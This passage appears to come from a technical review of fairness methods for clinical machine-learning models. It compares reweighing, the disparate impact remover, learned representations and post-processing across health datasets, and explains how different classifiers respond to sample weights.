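Learned fair representations replace a patient's features with new ones that reveal as little as possible about the protected attribute. In Zemel and colleagues' 2013 method, an optimiser chooses prototypes, which are typical points in the data, and describes each patient by the probability of belonging to each one. It selects prototypes that both groups belong to equally often but that still preserve the features and predict the label. A clinician would then see, for example, that a patient has a 60% probability of belonging to prototype 3, which is much harder to interpret than a blood pressure reading. The user must also weight group fairness, faithfulness to the original features and accuracy. Liang and colleagues searched 25 combinations of two of these weights and kept the third fixed. Rocha and Krohling tested a related method,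 an adversarial autoencoder, in which one network compresses and reconstructs each record while another predicts the patient's gender from the compressed version. They class it as in-processing, but their classifiers train on its output, much as in pre-processing. It narrowed the gender gap in TPR for all three classifiers on HIBA. On MIDAS, it widened the decision tree's gap from 0.066 to 0.140 and cut balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.58, even after 2,000 rounds of tuning.

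Optimised pre-processing can randomly change both features and labels, using probabilities that an optimiser chooses. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) keep the new data as close as possible to the original distribution while limiting how far the new labels may depend on the group and how much each person's record is expected to change. Without the second limit, replacing every record with that of a random person would count as a perfect solution. The method needs discrete data, so a team must divide values such as age and blood pressure into bands. Ten features with four bands each make over a million combinations. The team must also decide how serious each change is, for example whether moving a patient from high to normal blood pressure is worse than changing a diagnosis. New patients need the same transformation, and because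 it is random, two patients with identical records could receive different predictions. Liang and colleagues found that the method needed a lot of calibration. In their simulations, both this method and learned fair representations took longer to run than the disparate impact remover. Calmon and colleagues tested it on data about reoffending and income, so its effect on TPR gaps in health is an open question.

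### Weights that come from a search

The standard weights do not depend on the model's errors, so several newer methods use more information to choose weights. Liang and colleagues used linear programming to find weights that can vary with other features as well as group and label. In the reoffending data, their method reduced the gap in positive predictions slightly more than reweighing did. In a German credit data set with only 1,000 people, results for both methods varied widely between test samples.

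Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. There is still one weight for each combination of group and label. The search works as follows:

1. Generate 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2.
2. Train a random forest with each set and measure its performance and fairness by cross-validation.
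3. Favour the sets that offer the best trade-offs, and create 20 new sets by mixing their weights and making small random changes.
4. Keep the best 20 of the old and new sets, and repeat for 50 generations.

One run evaluates about 1,000 sets of weights. With tenfold cross-validation, that means about 10,000 model fits, while standard reweighing needs only one.

Saini and colleagues compared evolved weights with standard reweighing and equal weights on 11 data sets. Three were about health: a heart disease set with 303 patients and two sets of postpartum depression screening results. Each search optimized either accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), together with either the gap in positive predictions or a measure based on false negative rates.

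| Objectives | Data sets where evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and gap in positive predictions | 9 of 11 |
| AUC and gap in positive predictions | 8 of 11 |
| AUC and false negative measure | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy and false negative measure | 3 of 11 |

The benefit was therefore less common for the measure closest to true positive rate (TPR). In the postpartum depression data, evolved weights beat both alternatives on both fairness measures when the search also optimised accuracy, but on neither when it optimised AUC. In the heart disease data, evolved weights had an advantage for every pairing of a performance measure with a fairness measure except accuracy with the false negative measure.

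The false negative measure can also give a large gap between groups a low score. For each group, it multiplies the group's prevalence by the difference between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate, then takes the largest result. The first invented depression model missed 25% of women's cases, 40% of men's and 30% overall. This gives 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 for women and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 for men, so a TPR gap of 15 percentage points scores only 0.01. Scores are lower still for a rare disease, so the search may do little to reduce a serious gap.

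The comparison probably also favours evolved weights. Saini and colleagues scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs that its 1,000 models achieved on the test data. The evolved models had many different sets of weights, while the reweighed models shared one set and differed only in their random seeds. More variety makes it easier to find good trade-offs by chance. A clinic has to choose one model before seeing the test results, and the study does not show how well that model would do.

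Saini and colleagues also give a small example of how a search can improve a fairness score without helping anyone. A model gives a favourable prediction to nobody in group A and to 75% of group B. After reweighing, the rate in group B falls to 25%, while the rate in group A stays at zero. The gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25 and accuracy stays at 67%. A search for weights could narrow a TPR gap in the same way, by missing more cases in the group with the higher TPR.

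### Weights based on each patient's influence

The method of Yang and colleagues, IFFair, gives patients individual weights according to their effect on the model's errors in each group. It first trains an ordinary model, then uses a formula called an influence function to estimate what would happen without a particular patient:

influence of patient z on group a = sum over patients j in group a of ∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

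Here ∇L is the gradient of a patient's prediction error with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. A positive result means that patient z's record helps the model predict for the group, because removing it would increase the group's errors. IFFair looks for patients whose records help the advantaged group more than the disadvantaged one and lowers their weights, in some cases to zero. In the more flexible version, the optimiser reduces the weights by the smallest total amount that meets set targets for fairness and performance. The team then retrains the model with the new weights.

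In the medical care data, IFFair reduced the neural network's combined gap by race from 0.203 to 0.067. Accuracy stayed at 85.2%, but AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816. A simpler method, which weights each patient by the inverse frequency of their combination of race and label, reduced the gap to 0.098 but lowered accuracy to 78.5%.

Yang and colleagues also report that a separate gap for medical care fell from 0.153 to 0.046. They define it as the FPR gap, but the numbers look more like TPR gaps. In their bank data, for example, this gap is 0.120 for a neural network with 97% accuracy, although the rate of positive predictions differs by only 0.007 between groups. If few customers have the positive label, an FPR gap of 0.120 would make that rate differ by much more. If these are TPR gaps, the TPR gap for medical care fell by about 70%.

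The label in these data is use of care, which can understate need, as health spending can. The individual weights are also harder to justify than weights based on counts, because a team would have to explain why it discarded an accurate record for helping the model predict for the wrong group. For neural networks, the influence estimates are also approximate, since IFFair calculates them from the last layer only.

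### Continuous attributes and outcomes

To avoid dividing attributes such as age into bands, Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, replace the counts with estimated densities:

weight = ρ(attribute) × ρ(outcome) / ρ(attribute, outcome)

The density ρ measures how common values are near a given point. If 30-year-olds with hospital stays of about 20 days are half as common as they would be if age and length of stay were independent, each gets a weight of 2. Xi and Yu estimate densities either by counting neighbours within a fixed distance or by summing smooth curves placed over each data point. The team has to choose the distance or the curve width, and rare combinations can still get very large weights.

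Xi and Yu prove that the method makes predictions independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means that TPR and FPR are the same across groups. The proof covers only the training data and, like standard reweighing, requires that ill men's records look like ill women's and healthy men's like healthy women's.

When the attribute and outcome were both binary, FairReweighing gave the same results as standard reweighing. Xi and Yu tested both methods on heart disease data from 1,190 patients, averaging the results over 20 random splits into equal training and test sets. The equal opportunity difference between men and women fell from 0.120 to 0.010, and the average odds difference fell from 0.073 to 0.048. Accuracy dropped from 82.8% to 80.7%, or about 12 more errors among the 595 test patients. This is one of the clearer successes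 for count-based weights in health data, but Xi and Yu do not break down the extra errors by sex or type.

When Xi and Yu treated age as continuous in the same data, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.2%. A measure of how strongly predictions depended on age among patients with the same diagnosis fell from 0.008 to 0.005, where 0 means no dependence. Because this measure combines all ages into one number, a team would still need to compare TPR across age bands to see whether the model misses more cases at 40 or at 80.

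## Methods compared on the same patients

Xi and Yu's heart disease result is encouraging for reweighing, but another method might have done better for the same patients. A study can test this by applying several methods to one dataset with the same features and classifier. Few health studies do this. Of the 267 studies in the review by Liu and colleagues that tried to reduce bias, only 19 compared existing methods from more than one stage of model building.

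### Depression in four populations

Dang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, applying five methods to depression prediction in four datasets of very different sizes. The table gives their results for logistic regression before any mitigation.

| | LONGSCAN | FUUS | NHANES | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 911 | 4,184 | 36,259 | 461,033 |
| With depression | 363 (40%) | 528 (13%) | 3,168 (9%) | 18,112 (4%) |
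| Features (maximum) | 23 | 62 | 86 | 143 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| TPR gap, women minus men | 0.41 | Not significant | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Each dataset defines depression differently. In LONGSCAN, which followed American children at varying risk of maltreatment, participants answered questions about depression at 18. FUUS covers students at a compulsory medical visit in Nice, where a medical provider assessed those who screened positive. In NHANES, a sample of the US population, people are labelled as depressed if they score 10 or more on a nine-item questionnaire. The UK Biobank models predict a later diagnosis in people who did not have depression when they enrolled.

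The team fitted logistic regression and XGBoost models and tested them by cross-validation, with five folds for UK Biobank and ten for the other datasets. They chose the models' settings by further cross-validation within each training set. The default classification threshold was 0.5. Only 4% of the UK Biobank participants developed depression, so a calibrated model would give almost nobody a risk above 50%, and its balanced accuracy would be close to 0.5. The reported balanced accuracy was 0.729, which suggests that the training gave cases extra weight. If so, the models' outputs are not real-world risks.

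The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity, nationality, age, income, academic qualifications, cardiovascular disease and diabetes, although no dataset had all of them. In many comparisons, the group with more recorded depression also had the higher TPR, so reweighing should narrow the gap. This pattern held for women in three datasets, foreign students in Nice and people with low incomes in NHANES.

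Other gaps are harder to attribute to prevalence. In UK Biobank, people who did not know or did not give their ethnicity had the lowest TPR of any ethnic category. Comparing only the named ethnic groups would have missed this gap.

Dang and colleagues argue that larger samples and more features reduce bias, since the gap between the sexes was smallest in UK Biobank and largest in LONGSCAN. Sex was the most important feature in the LONGSCAN models and ranked much lower in the NHANES and UK Biobank models. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in age and in the prevalence and definition of depression. Fitting the same model to random samples of UK Biobank of different sizes would better test the effect of sample size.

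### How the five methods ranked

Suppression, reweighing and the disparate impact remover are pre-processing methods, and the other two are post-processing methods. Calibrated equalized odds, from Pleiss and colleagues, adjusts predictions to equalise one type of error, here the false negative rate. The team's own method lowers the threshold for disadvantaged groups until their sensitivity in the training data matches that of the whole population.

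To rank the methods, Dang and colleagues combined balanced accuracy (BAcc) and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) into one score:

score = (1 + β²) × BAcc × (1 − |EOD|) / (β² × BAcc + 1 − |EOD|)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, and β sets the weights. The team chose β = 0.5, which gives balanced accuracy 80% of the weight and equality of TPR 20%. They wanted to avoid rewarding a method that narrows the TPR gap by finding fewer cases overall.

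The preference for accuracy is stronger than it may appear. For a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 and a TPR gap of 0.10, losing one percentage point of balanced accuracy cancels out narrowing the gap by about six points. With β = 1, which weights the two equally, it would cancel out less than two points.

The team scored all 32 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute. Their threshold method ranked first in 18 and reweighing in 12. The disparate impact remover and calibrated equalized odds ranked first in one each, and suppression never ranked first.

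Dang and colleagues also report that the disparate impact remover, like reweighing and the threshold method, generally improved fairness substantially without compromising accuracy. It still did poorly in the ranking because the ranking counts only first places, so a useful method can rank low if another method usually does better.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | EOD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | −0.20 | 0.735 |
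| Disparate impact remover | 0.715 | −0.06 | 0.751 |
| Reweighing | 0.720 | −0.05 | 0.757 |
| Group thresholds | 0.725 | −0.06 | 0.760 |

Here the disparate impact remover cuts the gap by 70% and lowers balanced accuracy by half a percentage point. If this happened in all 32 combinations, the remover would beat the untreated model every time but never rank first.

A small loss of accuracy would also be unsurprising, since the remover erases group differences, including those that reflect health. Many features in these datasets are yes-or-no or graded answers, which produce tied values, and the remover handles ties badly.

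Reweighing came first in 12 combinations and the disparate impact remover in 1, but these counts don't show which of the two ranked higher in the 19 combinations where a post-processing method came first. The ranking also gives no margins, so some of the wins may be smaller than the variation between folds.

The ranking probably makes the threshold method look better than it is. Dang and colleagues devised both the method and the score, and the method directly targets the TPR gap that the score measures. They also point out that balanced accuracy changes little when a method alters predictions for a small group, so adjusting the threshold for one small ethnic group can close a large gap with almost no penalty to the method's score. The 32 combinations are not independent tests, because they come from four datasets and each pairing of dataset and attribute appears twice, once for each classifier.

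Suppression only partly closed the gaps, which suggests that other features carried information about the protected attributes. Research on postpartum depression in Medicaid patients, who have public insurance for people on low incomes, is consistent with this. According to *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, reweighing reduced bias between Black and White patients more than training without race did. Huang and colleagues report that reweighing changed the TPR difference from −0.19 to 0.02 for postpartum depression and from −0.11 to −0.02 for use of mental health services.

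### Income, a small dataset and untreated attributes

The effect of reweighing was clearest for the income gap in NHANES. Before mitigation, the mean TPR was 0.25 higher for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes. Reweighing was the best of the five methods here and reduced the difference to 0.09. This is within the conventional limit of 0.1, but the groups' confidence intervals still did not overlap. For every 100 people with depression in each group, the model would still find about nine more in the low-income group.

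The published TPRs after mitigation warrant some caution because they come only from the best of the five methods for each dataset and attribute. Picking the best result on the same test folds makes the TPR gap between groups look smaller than it is likely to be in new patients. Choosing the method on separate validation data would avoid this.

In LONGSCAN, every method significantly reduced balanced accuracy when the team used it to reduce the gap between the sexes. The team attributes this to the small dataset. With 363 cases and ten folds, each test fold contains about 36 cases, so the results vary a lot. The model's reliance on sex may also explain the drop. The untreated model relied on sex more than on any other feature and had a balanced accuracy of only 0.621, so reducing the influence of sex left little else to separate people with depression from people without it.

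Dang and colleagues also measured fairness on attributes that the methods did not target. It often got worse, although there was no uniform trend. Suppression was the most likely to make it worse, and the two post-processing methods were the least likely.

The team suggests that improving fairness for one attribute may worsen it for another when the two are negatively correlated. Suppose a model finds a smaller share of cases in men than in women, and a smaller share in high earners than in low earners. If most of the men in the data have low incomes, raising men's predicted risks also raises the share of cases found in low earners, which widens the income gap.

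### Hospital readmission in diabetes

Two studies predicted readmission using the same public records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals from 1999 to 2008. Raza (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, fitted a logistic regression and compared reweighing with the disparate impact remover, adversarial debiasing and calibrated equalized odds. Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method that trains the predictor against a second model, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output.

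| Method | Accuracy | AOD | EOD | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | −0.202 | −0.118 | 0.750 |
| Reweighing | 80.2% | −0.019 | 0.001 | 1.012 |
| Disparate impact remover | 67.7% | −0.021 | −0.017 | 0.913 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.5% | −0.042 | −0.022 | 0.835 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 62.9% | −0.044 | −0.025 | 0.132 |

All four methods brought the EOD close to zero, so they differ mainly in accuracy. Reweighing lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and the disparate impact remover lowered it by nearly 17. If those figures are right, the remover made the model much less useful for almost no extra gain in equality.

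But the figures are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Raza names three protected attributes (race, gender and age) but gives only one value per measure, without saying which attribute or combination it describes. Raza also lists a ratio of 0.132 for calibrated equalized odds but describes it in the text as above 1.25. The accuracy column is unclear too, because Raza defines the measure as balanced accuracy but discusses it as ordinary accuracy.

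A more serious problem is that Raza's pipeline debiases the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and the final evaluation uses the transformed data. If the test patients carried reweighing's weights, the method's accuracy and its disparate impact ratio of 1.012 may partly describe the weighted test set rather than real patients, although the EOD would not change. If the remover's repair was computed on all the data, it used the test patients' values to prepare the training set.

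Omidi (2021) reached a different conclusion about later-stage methods in the thesis *Enhancing Fairness in Supervised Machine Learning*. Omidi compared reweighing with adversarial debiasing and reject option classification, a post-processing method that changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The data covered diabetes readmission, heart failure survival, anxiety among Canadians during the COVID-19 pandemic, and bank credit.

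Omidi found that reject option classification reduced bias the most and lowered accuracy the most in all four datasets. Reweighing reduced bias less but lowered accuracy only slightly. Adversarial debiasing also lowered accuracy only slightly, except in the anxiety data, and Omidi judged it the best choice for neural networks. In Raza's study, however, adversarial debiasing lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by almost 19 percentage points.

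Reweighing reduced accuracy only slightly in both studies. Their results for adversarial debiasing differ even though the patients came from the same source, probably because each author prepared the data and built the models differently. A team choosing a method for readmission prediction would need to repeat the comparison on its own data before relying on either ranking.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

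Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, tested both pre-processing methods on a national survey of 55,647 adults in India aged 45 and over. They predicted underweight, overweight and a high waist measurement, and compared performance across four caste groups and five bands of household spending. The main classifier was LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, which they trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

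The untreated model's error rates differed widely between spending bands. For overweight, sensitivity was 0.37 in the lowest band and 0.84 in the highest, while specificity was 0.92 in the lowest and 0.51 in the highest. Overweight is more common in richer households, so we would expect this pattern when a single threshold is used for every band. Reweighing should be well suited to reducing these differences.

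Reweighing and the disparate impact remover changed the results only slightly. Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing, which alters some predictions to equalise false positive and false negative rates across groups, narrowed the differences between groups more. They did this by raising performance in the worst-served groups and lowering it in the best-served ones, which sometimes lowered the median across groups. Two in-processing methods also narrowed the gaps in sensitivity but sharply reduced overall performance.

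Reweighing may have had little effect because of how the software forms groups. Lee and colleagues used AIF360, whose original reweighing function compares one privileged set of people with one unprivileged set. If the team merged the five spending bands into two sets, the weights would equalise prevalence between the sets but leave the differences among the bands within each set. Fitting a separate model for each group also changed little, which is less surprising if every model used the same threshold.

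The paper's policy discussion recommends techniques "such as the Disparate Impact Remover", but the results give little reason to prefer it. The in-processing results are hard to compare with the others because adversarial debiasing replaced LightGBM with a neural network, which may account for some of the lost performance.

Reweighing did much better in a study of treatment for opioid addiction. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used 366,825 US treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019 to predict which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them more support. They trained four kinds of classifier on 70% of the episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

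All four untreated models flagged Black patients more often than White patients. In gradient boosting, the TPR was 23 percentage points higher for Black patients and the FPR was 27 points higher. Recorded early dropout rates differed much less, at 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. The models separated the two outcomes poorly, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69. When most predictions lie close to the threshold, a small difference in average risk can move many patients across it.

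Wang and colleagues compared reweighing with exponentiated gradient reduction and with separate thresholds for each group. Exponentiated gradient reduction is an in-processing method that retrains a model repeatedly with new weights until the gaps between groups fall within a set limit. For gradient boosting, the table shows the lowest group true positive rate (TPR) divided by the highest, where 1 means equality.

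| Attribute | Untreated | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ethnicity | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

As in the depression study, setting a separate threshold for each group worked best, although here it worked less well for the neural network. Reweighing did almost as well for race and ethnicity but was further behind for age. All three methods often narrowed a gap by increasing errors in at least one group, and the group thresholds sometimes increased them in every group.

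The age results also depend on the measure. For gradient boosting, reweighing raised the ratio of the lowest to the highest FPR across three age bands from 0.76 to 0.89, where 1 means equal rates. But the FPR gap between patients under 55 and older patients widened from 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points, although the paper's text describes this change as a reduction.

The number of episodes should make the results fairly precise, but the same person can appear more than once. Wang and colleagues split the episodes at random, so some patients may be in both the training and test data. Repeating the analysis on discharges from 2020 to 2023 gave similar patterns.

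### The disparate impact remover on its own and in combination

In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) tested the disparate impact remover alone and together with later-stage methods. They used data from 376,357 members of an Irish healthcare organisation and an XGBoost classifier to predict dissatisfaction with the service, not illness. They combined race, gender and age into ten groups and compared nine of them with the tenth, White men aged 65 and over.

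With the remover alone, the EOD moved further from zero in six of the nine groups, moved closer in two and stayed the same in one. For Black women aged 65 and over, it went from −0.18 to −0.24. For Asian men in the same age range, who had the widest gap, it improved from −0.55 to −0.49. Exponentiated gradient reduction did far better, leaving no group with a gap larger than 0.11. Adding the remover raised the largest gap to 0.15.

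However, the EOD in this study probably compares the shares of satisfied members whom the model classified correctly, rather than the shares of cases it missed. For Asian men, the untreated model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.33 and a statistical parity difference of −0.57, which together mean that about 85% of the comparison group received a "positive" prediction. The model's accuracy, recall and F1 score imply that it flagged only about a quarter of people as dissatisfied, so the positive prediction in the fairness measures must be satisfaction.

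If dissatisfaction is the condition to detect, that share is the specificity, so the results concern false alarms. They are evidence that the remover can leave large differences between groups or widen them, but they offer little evidence about whether it would help a model find more cases of an illness. Kennedy and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each group to maximise that group's F1 score, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the repair.

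Few health studies have directly tested the disparate impact remover. The review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) found it in only one of 35 studies, compared with nine that used sampling or reweighing. The review covered racial and ethnic bias and its search ended in November 2022, so it does not include the depression, Indian and Irish comparisons. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* also tests both pre-processing methods, and there is another comparison on medical spending.

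The broader review by Liu and colleagues, whose search ran to September 2024, found a similar preference for changing the mix of patients over editing their values. Of its 96 pre-processing studies, 82 used resampling, reweighing or augmentation, which creates extra training examples. The lack of studies on the disparate impact remover is not evidence that it fails, but the available results are mixed. It generally helped in the depression data, had little effect in India, and came with a large loss of accuracy in Raza's readmission model.

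### Why the results cannot simply be pooled

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate, would not work here because the studies measure different effects. Dang and colleagues report the difference between the highest and lowest group TPR, while Wang and colleagues report a ratio. A gap of 0.15 corresponds to a ratio of 0.80 if the two TPRs are 75% and 60%, but to 0.25 if they are 20% and 5%. Wang and colleagues also use EOD to mean the equalized odds difference, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

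The size of the gap also depends on the number of groups. The gap between the highest and lowest of five income bands tends to be larger than the gap between two sexes, even if chance is the only cause. Merging bands can make a gap disappear without changing any prediction.

Studies also use method names inconsistently. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a review of models based on health records, lists one study whose "reweighting" changes the balance of tasks during training, and another that weights patients by the inverse of their estimated probability of being in a group. Neither is Kamiran and Calders's method. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* describes "optimized preprocessing" with a repair level of 0.85, although a repair level is a setting of the disparate impact remover. A reviewer relying on the names could put these results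 in the wrong category.

Studies can apply the same method differently. In the Alzheimer's study, the team ran adversarial debiasing 100 times with different random seeds and kept the run with the best combination of performance and fairness. A method run only once would be at a disadvantage in that comparison. Choices about thresholds, software and the handling of test patients can also affect results as much as the choice of method.

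Published results may also overstate how well these methods work. In the 2026 systematic review, every team that tested a pre-processing or in-processing strategy reported that it was effective. The studies had no common definition of "effective", and none asked patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter. The reviewers suspect that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

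Some studies also use data from the same patients. Liu and colleagues found that 308 of the 467 studies they reviewed used only public datasets. Raza's and Omidi's readmission results come from the same hospital records, so counting them as two independent samples would overstate the evidence.

Finally, a pooled estimate needs the standard error of each change in the gap. This can't be calculated from the TPRs alone, because the models before and after pre-processing are tested on the same patients and their errors are related. Researchers would need to publish, for each group, how many cases both models found, how many each model alone found and how many neither found. Other teams could also use those counts to recalculate the gap in whichever form they needed.

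## How the choice of classifier changes the effect

Studies of the same method also disagree because they use different classifiers, which handle the weights or repaired values differently. Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, predicted high incomes from US census data. Reweighing moved the gap in true positive rate (women minus men) from −0.38 to 0.03 in a logistic regression, but left it at −0.53 in a nearest-neighbours model.

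### Where the weights enter

At each step of fitting a logistic regression, every patient contributes weight × (label − predicted risk) × feature value to the sum used to adjust a coefficient. No predicted risk is exactly 0 or 1, so every patient has some influence, and the weights can affect every coefficient. The shift in log-odds derived earlier therefore applies most directly to logistic regression.

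In a decision tree, the weights affect both the choice of splits and the predicted risk in each leaf, the final group that a patient reaches. The training algorithm chooses each split by how well it separates ill from healthy patients, and the weights change the proportions it compares. In a leaf with 10 men, 4 of whom have depression, the unweighted risk is 40%. With the weights from the depression example, the risk is 4 × 1.60 / (4 × 1.60 + 6 × 0.93), or 53%, so a tree with a threshold of 50% flags all 10 men instead of none.

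The effect of the weights also depends on the other patients in the leaf. If the leaf has 10 men and 10 women, with 4 cases of each sex, the weighted risk is 45% for everyone. The men's risk rises by less than it would in a leaf of their own. The women's risk also rises, although in a leaf of their own it would fall to 34%. A tree that rarely separates the sexes therefore produces only part of the intended shift. If every patient in a leaf is ill, the predicted risk is 100% whatever their weights, so when a tree grows until all its leaves are pure, the weights can affect its predictions only by changing its splits.

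Random forests inherit these properties from their trees. They usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split, which makes splits on the protected attribute rarer. XGBoost multiplies each patient's remaining error by the patient's weight when it fits a new tree. As the trees fit the training data more closely, the remaining errors shrink and the weights have less effect.

A support vector machine minimises

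½ × (size of the coefficients)² + C × sum of weight × max(0, 1 − y × score)

Here y is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The score gives the patient's side of the boundary and distance from it, and C sets how much errors matter. A patient who is on the correct side and outside the margin contributes zero, even with a weight of 1.60. Changing the weights can therefore move the boundary only through patients who are near it or on the wrong side.

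Plain nearest neighbours has no training error to weight, because it only stores the patients and counts votes among the closest ones. Some software multiplies each neighbour's vote by its weight. If 3 of a man's 7 nearest neighbours are men with depression and the other 4 are men without it, weighting raises the vote for depression from 43% to 56%. With only one neighbour, the weight makes no difference because the prediction is always that neighbour's label.

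### Neural networks that fit the training data closely

Neural networks can also be trained with each patient's error multiplied by a weight, but a large network can often classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still have an effect in that case. They trained an image network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

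The random starting point of training mattered about as much as the weights. After a majority vote over nine starting points for each weight, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images. Networks that differed only in their starting point agreed on 78%.

The effect fades because a weight only multiplies an existing error, and the errors approach zero once the network classifies everyone correctly. The theory behind the experiments covers a simpler case, a linear model with two classes that a straight boundary can separate. With long training, the model's boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their analysis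 also shows that the weights can matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting the training examples. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, did too, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. How strongly reweighing affects a network may therefore depend on settings that a team chose for unrelated reasons.

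These experiments used photographs and pairs of sentences, not patient records, but a health team can check its own network for the same problem. If the network classifies nearly all training patients correctly but a much smaller share of validation patients, the sample weights may have lost most of their influence. The team could then stop training earlier or strengthen the penalty, and see whether the TPR gap on validation data changes.

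### Reweighing an image network for brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that reweighing worked well in a medical image network, in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They created 2,002 synthetic three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template. Half had a "disease" deformation in one region. A second deformation nearby, which marked membership of a group, appeared in 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut for predicting disease.

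With these proportions, the weights are about 0.71 for diseased scans with the mark and 1.67 for those without it. The results are averages over five training runs.

| | Untreated | Reweighed |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, scans with the mark | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| TPR, scans without the mark | 73.5% | 84.7% |
| FPR, scans with the mark | 26.8% | 14.4% |
| FPR, scans without the mark | 7.8% | 16.3% |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% |

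Reweighing almost eliminated both gaps but lowered accuracy. When Stanley and colleagues trained the same network on a version of the scans without any marks, its accuracy was 84.8%. The untreated network had therefore gained about 3 points from the shortcut, and reweighing removed that gain.

The network used batch normalisation, and training stopped once the validation error had not improved for 15 rounds. Both choices may have helped the sample weights keep their effect. The scans also suited reweighing, because Stanley and colleagues kept the strength of the disease effect similar in both groups, which is close to the condition under which reweighing equalises TPR in theory.

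Two other methods did less well. "Unlearning", which trains the network until it can no longer predict the group, left a TPR gap of about 11 points. Using a separate network for each group left a gap of about 21 points, because each network was trained on very different numbers of diseased and healthy scans. The study tested only one network architecture, on artificial scans with a single source of bias. Stanley and colleagues note that reweighing has failed to narrow gaps in several real data sets.

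### How repaired values change distances, margins and splits

The disparate impact remover changes patients' feature values, so it affects classifiers differently from reweighing. It can strongly affect a nearest-neighbours model, which cannot use ordinary weights, because it changes the distances between patients. In the haemoglobin example, full repair moves a woman at 120 g/L and a man at 135 g/L both to 127.5 g/L, so the difference between them on that feature falls from 15 g/L to zero. Conversely, a woman and a man who both measure 130 g/L move to 137.5 and 122.5 g/L, so the model treats two people with the same blood result as quite different.

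A support vector machine can also change more under repair than under reweighing. A patient outside the margin has no influence on the boundary, and reweighing does not change that, but repair can move the patient into the margin by changing their feature values. A support vector machine with a curved boundary also relies on a measure of similarity between patients, and repair changes the similarity of many pairs at once.

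Decision trees respond only to the order of values. Full repair keeps the order within each sex, apart from ties and rounding, but changes how women and men rank against each other. A single split at 130 g/L therefore flags equal shares of the two sexes after repair. But a tree that first splits the patients by sex can then find the same divisions within each branch as it could before repair. Unlike logistic regression, a tree can undo the repair this way even when the groups differ in spread. Removing the protected attribute and checking for strong proxies are therefore especially important with trees, forests and boosting.

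### Four classifiers on the same Alzheimer's data

In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with four classifiers. The data covered 757 people, of whom 157 had Alzheimer's disease and 600 had mild cognitive impairment, a less severe loss of memory or thinking. The models used test scores, genetic data, brain volumes and other features to tell the two conditions apart. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is women's TPR minus men's.

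| Classifier | EOD, untreated | EOD, reweighing | EOD, remover | Balanced accuracy, untreated | Balanced accuracy, reweighing | Balanced accuracy, remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | −0.129 | −0.129 | −0.131 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| XGBoost | −0.134 | −0.102 | −0.132 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Random forest | −0.194 | −0.194 | −0.194 | 88.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Logistic regression | −0.036 | −0.004 | −0.003 | 85.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |

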